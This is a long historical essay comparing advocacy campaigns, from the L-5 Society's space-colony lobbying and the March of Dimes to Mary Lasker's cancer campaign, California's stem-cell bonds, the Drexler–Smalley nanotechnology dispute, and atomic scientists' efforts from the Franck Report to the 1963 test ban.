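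L-5's leaders founded a separate committee, Spacepac, which contributed to 11 candidates in 1982. It hoped to raise $100,000 for 1984 but spent only about $30,000 that year, mostly on letters and telephone calls in support of a space station. The phone tree was probably more useful than the donations. By 1984 the tree had about 18,000 names, and Spacepac claimed it could place 2,000 calls to any office within 48 hours.

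Michaud suggested that the groups might have built a larger PAC by joining together, but even a PAC ten times as large would have been a minor donor. The Anti-Saloon League could threaten legislators because it could move enough votes in their districts to defeat them, and nobody showed that space enthusiasts could do the same.

### A space station and space weapons

Gerald Driggers, an aerospace engineer who became L-5's president in November 1979, wanted to make it "a respectable public interest organization". Early in 1980 he shifted its emphasis from colonies to a permanently crewed space station. He hoped aerospace companies would pay for the new approach, but they gave very little, and he eventually had to resign after drawing on his own savings. The society kept the new emphasis after he left, and its publications mentioned colonies less and less after the defeat over solar power satellites.

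The L-5 Society's membership kept growing, helped by a mail campaign aimed at science fiction readers, and reached about 9,500 in 1984, with more than 70 chapters. That January, President Reagan proposed a space station. L-5 and Spacepac campaigned for the funding, but in the conclusion of his 1986 book, Michaud credits the decision largely to lobbying by NASA, support from the aerospace industry and Reagan's own convictions.

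Reagan also divided the movement in March 1983, when he proposed a defence against nuclear missiles. Parts of this defence might be based in space. Pournelle had been promoting the idea through a council of writers, engineers and former astronauts that first met in January 1981. He believed the council's reports had influenced the White House, though an official who had worked for Reagan's science adviser doubted they ever reached the president. Keith Henson supported missile defence partly because he thought it might speed up settlement. Campaign for Space endorsed Reagan in 1984 but rejected weapons in space. The Planetary Society was by far the largest of the groups, with some 130,000 members. Its president, Carl Sagan, called instead for a joint American and Soviet landing on Mars.

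Michaud noticed that those who hoped for mass migration into space might be repeating the history of the first movement, which had turned to the military out of frustration. The second movement's turn to missile defence was much less productive. Von Braun's army sponsors had needed a large rocket, which could also reach orbit, but Henson later complained that the missile-defence plans made no use of materials from the Moon or asteroids, which he considered the only way to get more than a handful of people into space.

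### Henson's post-mortem and the merger

By 1984 L-5 was discussing a merger with the National Space Institute, a more conventional group of about the same size. Michaud cites falling membership in both groups as an important reason. The two merged in 1987 to form the National Space Society.

Henson (1989), in *Postmortem on L5*, blamed the change of goal. He analysed the L5 Society in terms of memes, ideas that spread from person to person and compete for attention. He argued that the idea of space colonies had spread quickly in the mid-1970s because the energy crisis gave it an economic purpose and forecasts of exhausted resources made people want a hopeful alternative. It also promised believers a chance of going themselves. He wrote that there was "no reason to go, and no way to get there" once cheaper oil had removed the economic purpose and the Space Shuttle had flown late and cost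 too much.

Henson thought Driggers's space station appealed to more people but much less strongly, because few people will work hard to send a handful of astronauts into space. Henson argued that the new goal "pulled the heart out of L5" and left it competing with the National Space Institute for the same supporters and money, which made a merger or the end of one group almost inevitable. Henson reported that the merged society had half the members it needed and was losing more.

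Henson was mourning a society he had helped found, and the figures only partly support his account. Membership more than doubled in the four years after the society changed its goal. Henson attributed some of this growth to publicity from the treaty fight and said that the newcomers were less dedicated, but about 300 members were still giving 20 hours a week in 1984. Keeping the old goal would also have been hard, because members could see that O'Neill's date for the first construction site had passed in 1982 with no site and no money for one. Driggers may have weakened the society's appeal, but he was also trying to save it after O'Neill's forecast failed.

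### What was built

Sixteen nations, led by the United States, later built the International Space Station, but nobody has built O'Neill's colonies or the solar power satellites meant to fund them.

Michaud concluded that, except on the Moon Treaty, the citizens' groups had played no significant part in most major American space decisions after 1972. He thought they had more influence through the people and ideas that passed through them. Some former members joined congressional staffs and private launch companies, and helped win official backing for private rockets. The groups also discussed unconventional proposals, such as using lunar materials, until engineers and officials began to take them seriously.

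He also thought the groups were slowly changing the political culture, which polling can partly test. Bainbridge cites a long-running survey in which the share of Americans who wanted to cut space spending fell from 61.4 per cent in 1973 to 42.2 per cent in 1998. The share who wanted to increase it rose only from 7.8 to 10.8 per cent. It peaked at 18.9 per cent in 1988, which Bainbridge links to the Shuttle's return to flight after the Challenger disaster. The societies may have helped to soften opposition, but they and everyone else who promoted spaceflight added little to the share who wanted to spend more on it.

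## Campaigns for public money for cures and technologies not yet invented, 1938 to 2026

The L-5 Society failed to persuade Congress to spend $5.5 million on studies of solar power satellites. Three campaigns for medical research, on polio, cancer and stem cells, also sought money for things nobody had invented, and they raised far more. The US government also spent heavily under the name "nanotechnology", which futurists had made famous, but the money funded other people's work.

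### Dimes against polio

President Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had paralysed from the waist down at 39, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. Medical charities had usually relied on a few rich donors, but the foundation asked everyone for a dime. The comedian Eddie Cantor named the appeal the March of Dimes and announced it on his radio show. So many coins reached the White House that trucks had to carry them to the Treasury, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The March of Dimes campaign for a polio vaccine offers a model* (2026). The appeal raised $18.9 million in 1945, according to the National Archives' *The dimes that saved lives* (2011), and $66.9 million in 1954.

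Local volunteers did much of the collecting. In January 1950 more than 2,300 women in Phoenix, Arizona, visited every house with its porch light on and raised $44,890 in an hour, nearly $20 per volunteer. The foundation extended the drive nationwide the next year and gave its chapters plan books for canvassing their neighbourhoods. Collecting door to door probably eased Olson's free-rider problem, because a dime was a small sum to give and a neighbour on the doorstep is harder to refuse than a letter.

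The foundation also paid for treatment, so it could show donors results long before it had a vaccine. Its first official poster child, six-year-old Donald Anderson, appeared in 1946 in two pictures, one in a hospital bed and one walking, under the words "Your dimes did this for me!" PBS reports that by 1954 the foundation was taking nearly half of all donations to American health charities. Tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were all bigger threats, but donations depended more on fear and good organisation than on the number of deaths.

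Publicity could create demand for a treatment before researchers knew whether it worked. In the early 1950s, researchers enrolled more than 55,000 children to test whether gamma globulin, a blood product, prevented paralysis from polio. *The clinical trials on gamma globulin for polio* (Mawdsley, 2017) found that more families came than the researchers expected, and that the researchers struggled to keep control of the experiment and later hid the extent of the problems.

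The 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine involved 1.8 million children (Mesirow, 2017), though not all of them received the vaccine. It was the largest medical experiment the country had seen. The results, announced on 12 April 1955, showed that the vaccine gave 80 to 90 per cent protection, according to *Fool’s-gold science*. By 1957 polio incidence had fallen by 90 per cent.

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that the government licensed the vaccine within a day, under political pressure. One manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, had failed to kill all the virus in its doses, and the live virus paralysed or killed some recipients. Officials withdrew the vaccine on 27 April, and vaccination resumed after an investigation.

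Scientists would very likely have produced a polio vaccine without the March of Dimes, but probably later. The 1954 vaccine trial is the best evidence that the early organising mattered, because it needed parents across the country to volunteer their children for an unproven injection. A sponsor that started recruiting that year would not have had the local chapters or the parents' trust that the foundation had spent 16 years building.

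### Mary Lasker's war on cancer

Mary Lasker was a philanthropist whose husband, Albert, had made his fortune in advertising. In the early 1940s her housekeeper fell ill with cancer, and Lasker discovered how little anyone could do about it. The main cancer charity, the American Society for the Control of Cancer, had 1,000 members and a budget of $102,000, and spent none of it on research. The National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* describes how the Laskers and their business allies took over its board from the physicians and renamed it the American Cancer Society in 1944. The takeover gave Lasker a national lobby without her having to found one. Using modern advertising, the society raised $14 million in 1948 and spent a quarter of it on research grants.

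She then lobbied Congress by making campaign contributions, supplying witnesses for hearings, and comparing the cancer budget with military spending and cancer deaths with deaths in war. The federal National Cancer Institute received $1.75 million in fiscal 1946 and $110 million in 1961.

Lasker was impatient for treatments, especially after cancer killed her husband in 1952. She backed chemotherapy after her ally Sidney Farber used drugs to produce remissions in children with leukaemia. Congress provided $3 million for chemotherapy in 1954, and three years later the institute was spending almost half its budget on testing chemical compounds. The programme's first director predicted that "the complete cure" was almost sure to come next. By the 1980s about 30 drugs could treat human cancers, and they helped children in particular.

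In December 1969, five months after the first Moon landing, Lasker's Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer bought full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." They quoted Farber's view that a cure was very close and that the country lacked only the will, the money and the kind of planning that had put a man on the Moon. Lasker also wanted a separate cancer agency that would report directly to the president, as NASA did.

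The rivalry between President Nixon and Senator Edward Kennedy opened what Kingdon calls a policy window, and Lasker already had a proposal and a lobby. In January 1971 Kennedy became chairman of an important health subcommittee. Nixon thought Kennedy might run against him in 1972, and *Lasker, Mary Woodward* explains that he took up the search for a cure partly to deny Kennedy the issue. When the bill stalled in the Senate, Lasker's friend Ann Landers, an advice columnist, wrote a column supporting it, and readers flooded senators with mail. To influence the House, Lasker's committee ran advertisements quoting the column in selected members' districts. In an interview held by Columbia University, Lasker recalled that this "absolutely shocked the people in the House", who had never faced such advertisements.

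Scientists fought the separate agency. James Shannon, a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which included the cancer institute, wanted new money to go to basic research and complained of policy made by "uncritical zealots". The National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed on 23 December 1971, was a compromise. It kept the cancer institute inside the NIH but let it send its budget requests straight to the White House. It also provided $1.59 billion over three years.

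The Act delivered much of what it paid for directly. It created the first federally designated cancer centres and expanded a national network for clinical trials. There are now 71 such centres, according to The ASCO Post's *The National Cancer Act of 1971*. But the Act's budgets barely kept up with inflation in the 1970s, and no general cure appeared. Biologists in 1971 did not know the basic mechanisms of cancer, and Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's cancer research institute, had warned that an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the Moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity".

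Fifty years later many cancers were far less deadly, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. The research Lasker paid for deserves part of the credit, as do earlier detection and less smoking, which some of her critics had wanted to fund instead. But Lasker had suggested that cancer could be conquered within years, and the disappointment weakened her influence. The ASCO Post's *A Leading Light in Cancer Advances* dates the decline to the end of the 1970s. The institutions outlasted her influence, as Downs would have predicted.

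### California's stem-cell bonds

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of tissue, and in the early 2000s many scientists hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. President George W. Bush limited federal funding to about 20 existing lines of cells. Robert Klein, a Californian property investor, responded by writing Proposition 71, a ballot measure for the state to borrow $3 billion for the research. It passed in November 2004 with 59.05 per cent of the vote, after a campaign that raised $24.33 million. With interest, the expected cost was about $6 billion over 30 years, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71, Stem Cell Research Initiative (2004)*.

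The measure's text, printed in the California State Controller's *Text of Proposed Laws*, stated that about half of California's families had a member with a condition that stem cells "could potentially" treat or cure, such as diabetes, heart disease, Alzheimer's or cancer. This gave most voters a way to connect stem cell research with a relative.

Klein also protected the money. The measure created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) through an amendment to the state constitution, which barred the legislature and the governor from diverting its funds. A drop in public interest therefore could not cut off the funding, at least until the bonds ran out. Ten of the 29 seats on the governing board went to representatives of patients' groups for named diseases, and the chair and vice-chair also had to come from such groups. Members could vote on grants for diseases that they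 or their families had.

That happened in 2019. Klein returned with Proposition 14, which asked for another $5.5 billion and which more than 70 patients' organisations supported. By then the original reason had gone, because President Obama had lifted most of the federal restrictions in 2009. Most of the newspapers with editorials listed in Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 14, Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)* opposed the measure. Supporters raised $19.73 million and opponents $1,350, but it passed with only 51.09 per cent of the vote, the narrowest victory among that year's 12 measures, according to CBS News' *Proposition 14 Stem Cell Research Funding Initiative Approved by California Voters*.

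The campaign's official *Argument in Favor of Proposition 14*, published by the California Secretary of State, listed approved treatments for two fatal blood cancers among the institute's successes. But Capitol Weekly's *CIRM gets first approval of a one-and-done gene therapy* reports that no therapy the institute had financed won federal approval until March 2026. The campaign may have been counting drugs whose early research the institute had supported.

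Kresladi, the therapy approved in 2026, repairs the immune systems of children with LAD-I, a rare inherited disorder. Perhaps several hundred people in the world could use it. CIRM had put $5.9 million into the trial, in which doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, successfully treated three siblings in 2020. A second approval seemed possible for a muscular dystrophy treatment in which CIRM had invested $3.4 million, but in November the FDA rejected the treatment for the second time. Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, reports that the regulator accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of the rules meant to keep the study blind.

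The institute has done more than its count of approved therapies suggests. It has supported 119 clinical trials, and CIRM's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) counts more than 4,300 people who had agreed to take part in trials it funded. In 2014, a therapy it paid for cured a child of "bubble boy" disease, a severe immune deficiency. New treatments also commonly take more than a decade to develop. But voters heard in 2004 about diseases affecting half of all families, and 22 years later they have one approved therapy, for a disorder that affects about one person in a million. The estimated full cost to taxpayers is $12 billion. The San Francisco Chronicle blamed such promotion for helping a trade in unproven stem-cell treatments grow, but did not hold the institute responsible for the sellers.

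The institute now has about $1.05 billion left for clinical-stage work and has become more selective. In September 2026 its board turned down a $12 million trial for Fanconi anaemia, another rare disease, although scientific reviewers had scored it 90 out of 100 and a father of two girls with the disease had spoken in its favour. *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency* (Jensen, 2026) reports that conflicts of interest left only 11 of the 35 board members free to vote. Californians will vote in March 2028 on a $7.5 billion bond, but it would fund many kinds of research, from medicine to wildfires, according to UC Irvine's *SB 895*.

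### Nanotechnology without Drexler

Eric Drexler, who had lobbied Congress for the L-5 Society, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to spread the idea of molecular nanotechnology and prepare people for it. He proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build things by positioning molecules so that they reacted in exactly the right place. Factories based on them could in principle make almost any product cheaply and with atomic precision. Drexler's books gave the word "nanotechnology" its popular meaning.

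Many chemists and physicists were meanwhile studying very small structures for more ordinary purposes, such as new materials and coatings, and they also called their work nanotechnology. The federal government brought this work together in the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in Wired that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology could be dangerously abused. According to the Foresight Institute, this alarmed Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist and the initiative's leading scientific spokesman, because it threatened the funding. Foresight was a party to the quarrel, but the worry it attributes to Smalley is plausible, because researchers who had just won public money had good reason to avoid being associated with a catastrophe.

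Smalley argued in Scientific American in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He wrote that putting every atom in its place would need "magic fingers". A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, so controlling each one would take more fingers than could fit in the space, and the atoms would stick to the fingers.

Drexler answered in an open letter. Chemical & Engineering News published the exchange in December 2003 as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Drexler said his machines needed no such fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already build precise molecules without them, and that a machine could similarly bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that pushing two molecules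 together does not ensure the desired reaction. Drexler pointed out that his design did not depend on water or on the chemistry of living cells.

The enzyme example answers Smalley's original argument by showing that precise construction is possible without a finger for each atom, but it does not show that a machine could do the same with diamond or steel. Smalley wanted chemistry that somebody could try in a laboratory, while Drexler was defending the design of a machine that nobody yet had the tools to build. Experiments might have narrowed the disagreement, but the federal programme was not set up to fund them.

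Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in the same weeks. Drexler's supporters had hoped it would order a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final text, now in the U.S. Code, instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Chemists already knew that this worked. *TNT Weekly*, a newsletter reproduced by the Foresight Institute, compared the study to one on "the feasibility of sharpening a stick with a sharp knife". Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) urged readers to ask their representatives for a study of molecular manufacturing, but Congress had already passed the Act.

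The National Research Council, which carried out the review, looked at Drexler's question anyway. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute welcomed the recommendation to experiment, but it was a small gain after two decades of advocacy.

The New Atlantis (2004) suggested that politicians were thinking of Drexler's factories when they voted for the money, rather than the stain-proof trousers that industry was then selling. If so, the scientists and companies took the label and the excitement attached to it while rejecting the idea that had produced them. Smalley's side could fairly reply that researchers had been working at this scale without Drexler's help, and that public money should go to work that was producing results. Both views can be true, and the programme probably owed some of its appeal to Drexler,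 though he had no way to get anything in return.

### What patients supplied

Nanotechnology won federal money without patients to campaign for it, but patients make a request much harder to refuse. Legislators could meet people with cancer, and voters in 2004 knew people with the diseases on Klein's list. Campaigns for molecular assemblers and space colonies have no equivalent, because nobody is ill for lack of either. Longevity parties have a related difficulty, because everyone ages but few people think of themselves as patients.

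Patients' campaigners also asked for things that legislators already knew how to provide. Lasker wanted a larger budget for an existing institute, and she lost only her one unfamiliar demand, the separate agency. A clear request is not enough, though, since the L-5 Society's request for $5.5 million was as clear as any of hers. Drexler's supporters wanted only a study, which should have been cheap, but ordering it meant taking seriously an idea that the government's scientific advisers called impossible.

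Medicine also offers partial successes. A drug that works against one childhood leukaemia saves those children even if it does nothing for other cancers, and campaigners can bring those children before a committee the next year. An incomplete molecular assembler can't build anything, so Drexler had only calculations and designs to offer. Only specialists could judge them, and the most prominent specialists opposed him. Luke Muehlhauser, who has studied how new research fields grow, counts molecular nanotechnology among those that met hostility from established scientists.

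The campaigns differed just as much in who controlled the money. The polio foundation raised its own funds and chose which researchers to support. Klein's ballot measure reserved seats for patients' groups on the board of the agency that would spend the bonds. Foresight's supporters had no seat from which to object when Congress replaced "manufacturing" with "self-assembly". Futurists could have sought reserved seats too, since the tactic doesn't depend on having patients, but it requires enough influence to shape the law before it passes. Klein, a rich sponsor with a ballot measure, had far more of that influence than Foresight, a small institute with a newsletter.

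## The atomic scientists and the movement for world government, 1945 to 1963

Robert Klein wrote patients' seats into the law that funded stem-cell research, but the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, had no comparable say over what they made. They knew about the weapon before the public did, so they could organise before it appeared, but they could lawfully discuss it only within the project and with officials. After Hiroshima they could speak openly, and within months they had helped defeat an Army-backed bill on atomic energy. Their push for international control of atomic weapons failed, as did a broader movement for world government. A later campaign against nuclear tests, which demanded less, was more successful.

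### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret report for the War Department on the bomb's political consequences. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science and Russia almost certainly had uranium. The scientists thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

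The scientists advised against an early surprise attack on Japan, whether or not international control of the bomb was possible. If control was possible, they thought such an attack would probably ruin it, since other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon, used it without warning and then proposed to ban it. They suggested first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it against Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. If control was impossible, they thought the country should put off even a demonstration, because a demonstration would start the arms race, and in five or six years the United States would have a large stockpile.

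Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was away. Franck had to give the report to an assistant. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, had attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. The Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy, had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb on Japan without warning. It reached the same conclusion on 21 June, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) records. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

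### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, had drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic research. Szilard had feared a German bomb, and once Germany was defeated he started a petition to President Truman. In the first version, dated 3 July 1945, he asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. According to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he then softened the demand to attract more support. In the final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard and 69 colleagues asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published detailed peace terms and Japan had refused them. They signed it on 17 July.

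At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, at least 67 people signed a separate version of Leo Szilard's petition, calling for a demonstration of the bomb. Gest, who was one of them, later searched the archives and counted about 152 signatures on all the versions (*The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*). None came from Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate the petition there.

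Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he reluctantly gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad, and Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file. The bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later. A 1946 War Department memorandum explained that the proper authorities had already settled the question. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

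Because the project was secret, the scientists could not appeal to newspapers, Congress or voters, and the officials they wanted to overrule decided who could read their argument. But a better route to the president might not have changed the outcome. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. The scientists were also divided. In a poll at the Chicago laboratory, 46 per cent favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 15 per cent favoured whatever use was militarily most effective. Nichols later added the two figures and reported that 61 per cent had wanted to use the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Szilard said that he had not expected to change the decision, but wanted the scientists' objection on record.

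### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass a law on atomic energy quickly. Two War Department legal advisers had been working on a draft with the Interim Committee since before the bombing. Their draft became the May–Johnson bill, which would have set up a commission with sweeping powers and allowed military officers to hold its two most powerful posts. Garisto, in a history for the American Physical Society, reports that anyone who broke the bill's secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Representative Andrew May allowed one day of hearings, at which Groves and the government's leading science administrators supported the bill.

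Under Kingdon's theory, the War Department should have won because it had a finished proposal when a policy window opened. The scientists had no bill, but they were already loosely organised, partly because the Army had gathered them in a few laboratories. Some had been active in the American Association of Scientific Workers, a left-wing body founded in 1938. Scientists at Oak Ridge had formed an association to discuss the bomb before the Army used it. Franck's committee became the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded that September.

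By the end of October the four main laboratories had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. In November local associations joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small office and one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The scientists also gained much larger allies, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a trade union federation.

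Few lobbyists had as much bargaining power as the atomic scientists. Legislators wanted to meet the people who had built the bomb and needed them to explain it, and the government needed their labour. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Piven and Cloward thought poor people's power lay in disruption. The scientists could also threaten disruption, and they had access to Congress.

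May granted a second day of hearings, and Truman withdrew his support for May's bill before the end of November. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new committee on atomic energy, spent the following weeks learning the subject with the physicist Edward Condon as his adviser, and introduced a rival bill on 20 December. Its first version reflected the views of the Manhattan Project scientists, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (The President and the Bomb).

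The bill had other opponents besides the scientists. Senators had doubts about the military posts, and one of Truman's senior officials gave him a list of the bill's faults. But the president, the War Department and several of the most famous physicists, including Oppenheimer, had accepted it in October. It would probably have passed that autumn if the younger scientists had not campaigned against it. Their claim to have changed the outcome is therefore much stronger than the L-5 Society's claim to have beaten the Moon treaty.

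### What the McMahon Act gave and took away

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August, gave the scientists the civilian control they wanted. Five full-time commissioners appointed by the president took over the Manhattan Project's plants and weapons. The armed forces got a liaison committee that could appeal to the president through the service secretaries. A serving officer could also run the division responsible for weapons, but the Army no longer controlled the physicists' research.

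The scientists did badly on openness. The Act created "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. All of it was secret unless the commission decided otherwise, so a physicist's new discovery could be secret from the moment it was made. Anyone who disclosed such data in order to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it, whereas the May–Johnson bill had proposed ten-year sentences. The FBI had to investigate new employees.

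The Act also stopped the commission from exchanging information with other countries, even about industrial uses, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb. Congress first allowed limited exchanges of restricted data in 1951.

News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while senators were still working on McMahon's bill, and strengthened those who wanted tighter secrecy. Garisto mentions only "some changes" to the secrecy provisions, and the National WWII Museum writes that the law relaxed restrictions on sharing scientific knowledge. Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with the law's text, which says that the commission should encourage the spread of scientific information but also includes the death penalty and a ban on exchanging information with other countries. The scientists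 had organised quickly enough to stop a bill they disliked, but they could not protect their own bill through seven months of hearings and amendments.

### The plan for international control

The scientists had expected domestic law to matter less than an agreement with the Soviet Union. Franck's committee had suggested rationing uranium ore, or tracking every pound of it, and had warned that a treaty without real controls would be worthless. In early 1946 a government committee under Dean Acheson and its board of consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including Oppenheimer, worked out a more ambitious plan. The consultants rejected inspection as the main safeguard because they thought it would need a huge number of inspectors, doing detective work that good scientists would refuse, and would cause constant friction with governments.

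The consultants proposed instead that an international authority should carry out the dangerous work, such as mining uranium and making bomb material, and leave the rest to nations and private researchers. Inspectors would no longer have to judge what a country meant to do with an enrichment plant, because merely having one would break the rules. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) set out the plan and acknowledged that the United States would have to disclose secret information. This would end the American monopoly sooner, but the consultants thought it would end anyway.

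Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then set up controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no practical effect without Soviet agreement.

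Baruch's attack on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, and some of the scientists blamed him. The order of steps was a deeper problem. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own research while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and trust the Soviet Union to accept inspection later. The McMahon Act, signed during the talks, made the American position more rigid by forbidding any sharing until safeguards were in place. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies had told him about the American project long before Hiroshima. A gentler negotiator would probably have failed too, and a demonstration of the bomb on a barren island is unlikely to have created the trust Franck hoped for.

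In November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists was still quoting an American delegate who said that only a minority of nations was holding out against international control. The Soviet Union, the only country besides the United States that had the bomb, was part of that minority.

### The United World Federalists

After Hiroshima, many people, including Albert Einstein and Norman Cousins, concluded that only a world government could prevent atomic war. Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, made the argument in an essay published within weeks of the bombing. In February 1947 several American groups merged at Asheville, North Carolina, to form the United World Federalists. Their first president was Cord Meyer, a 26-year-old former marine who had fought in the war. The federalists wanted the United Nations to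 become a federation with its own laws and armed forces, but with powers limited to keeping the peace.

The organisation grew fast, and at its height in 1949 it had about 47,000 members in some 720 chapters, roughly five times the L-5 Society's peak membership. More than 20 state legislatures passed resolutions in favour of world federation, and a few asked for a convention to amend the US Constitution so that the country could join one. In June 1949 the movement's allies in Congress introduced a resolution to make the development of the United Nations into a world federation "a fundamental objective" of American foreign policy. It eventually had 111 sponsors in the House, just over a quarter of the members, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford. Twenty-one senators backed a similar text. Committees held hearings, but neither chamber adopted its version.

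These resolutions were easy to support because they committed nobody to a particular step. The Anti-Saloon League had asked legislators to vote for specific bills and punished those who refused. The World Federalists had no comparable threat. Unlike the League, they also could not succeed through American legislators alone, because a world federation required the Soviet Union, which denounced the idea as a cover for American domination. Social Credit had a similar problem when it won power in Alberta, because its plan depended on a government it did not control.

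The movement was losing ground before the Korean War. The United States joined NATO in 1949, and a rival group, the Atlantic Union Committee, drew away supporters who preferred a federation of democracies. Veterans' and patriotic organisations attacked world government as disloyal. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, members left in large numbers and many state legislatures repealed their resolutions. Cord Meyer, who had been the first president of the United World Federalists, joined the CIA in 1951. In 1952 Congress forbade American contributions to any international body that promoted world government.

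In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist David Meyer writes that this first wave of concern ended because fear of the Soviet Union came to outstrip fear of nuclear war. People were still interested in the bomb, but they had started to see it as protection. This differs from Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which concern fades because people get bored.

### Fallout and the test-ban campaign

The next wave began with an accident at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, where the United States tested a hydrogen bomb on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected four to six megatons, but it yielded about fourteen, according to press reports collected in *Experiment in Annihilation*. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb.

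Fallout let campaigners speak for people who were already exposed to harm, whereas world government was a remedy for a war that might never happen. Each test in the atmosphere released radioactive material, including strontium-90, which resembles calcium chemically and so passes from grass to cows to milk and then into children's bones. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth in 1958 to measure strontium-90, and in 1961 they reported that levels had risen in children born during the early 1950s. Parents could now see that the issue affected their own families, as voters in California later could with stem-cell research.

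In 1957 Cousins and others founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE. It launched publicly that November with a full-page newspaper advertisement, and by the following summer it had about 25,000 members in 130 chapters. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In Britain the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began its marches in 1958, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day protest organised by Women Strike for Peace.

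Many of SANE's founders came from world-government or pacifist groups that had survived the early 1950s, and Cousins had been a leader of the United World Federalists. The National Woman's Party passed people and experience to later feminists in a similar way. SANE was just as vulnerable to accusations of communism as the earlier movement. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd, a hard-line anti-communist who opposed a test ban, investigated communists in SANE. Its leaders responded by excluding communists, and SANE lost a large part of its New York membership as a result.

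The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in November 1958. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to war. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, partly because the Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to detect them.

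### Who won the treaty?

Historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives the movement much of the credit for the 1963 test ban treaty. He uses government records to show that leaders worried about public opinion on testing, and points out that campaigners took part in the diplomacy. Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then helped organise the American campaign for ratification. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, credited SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling with moving the president towards the treaty.

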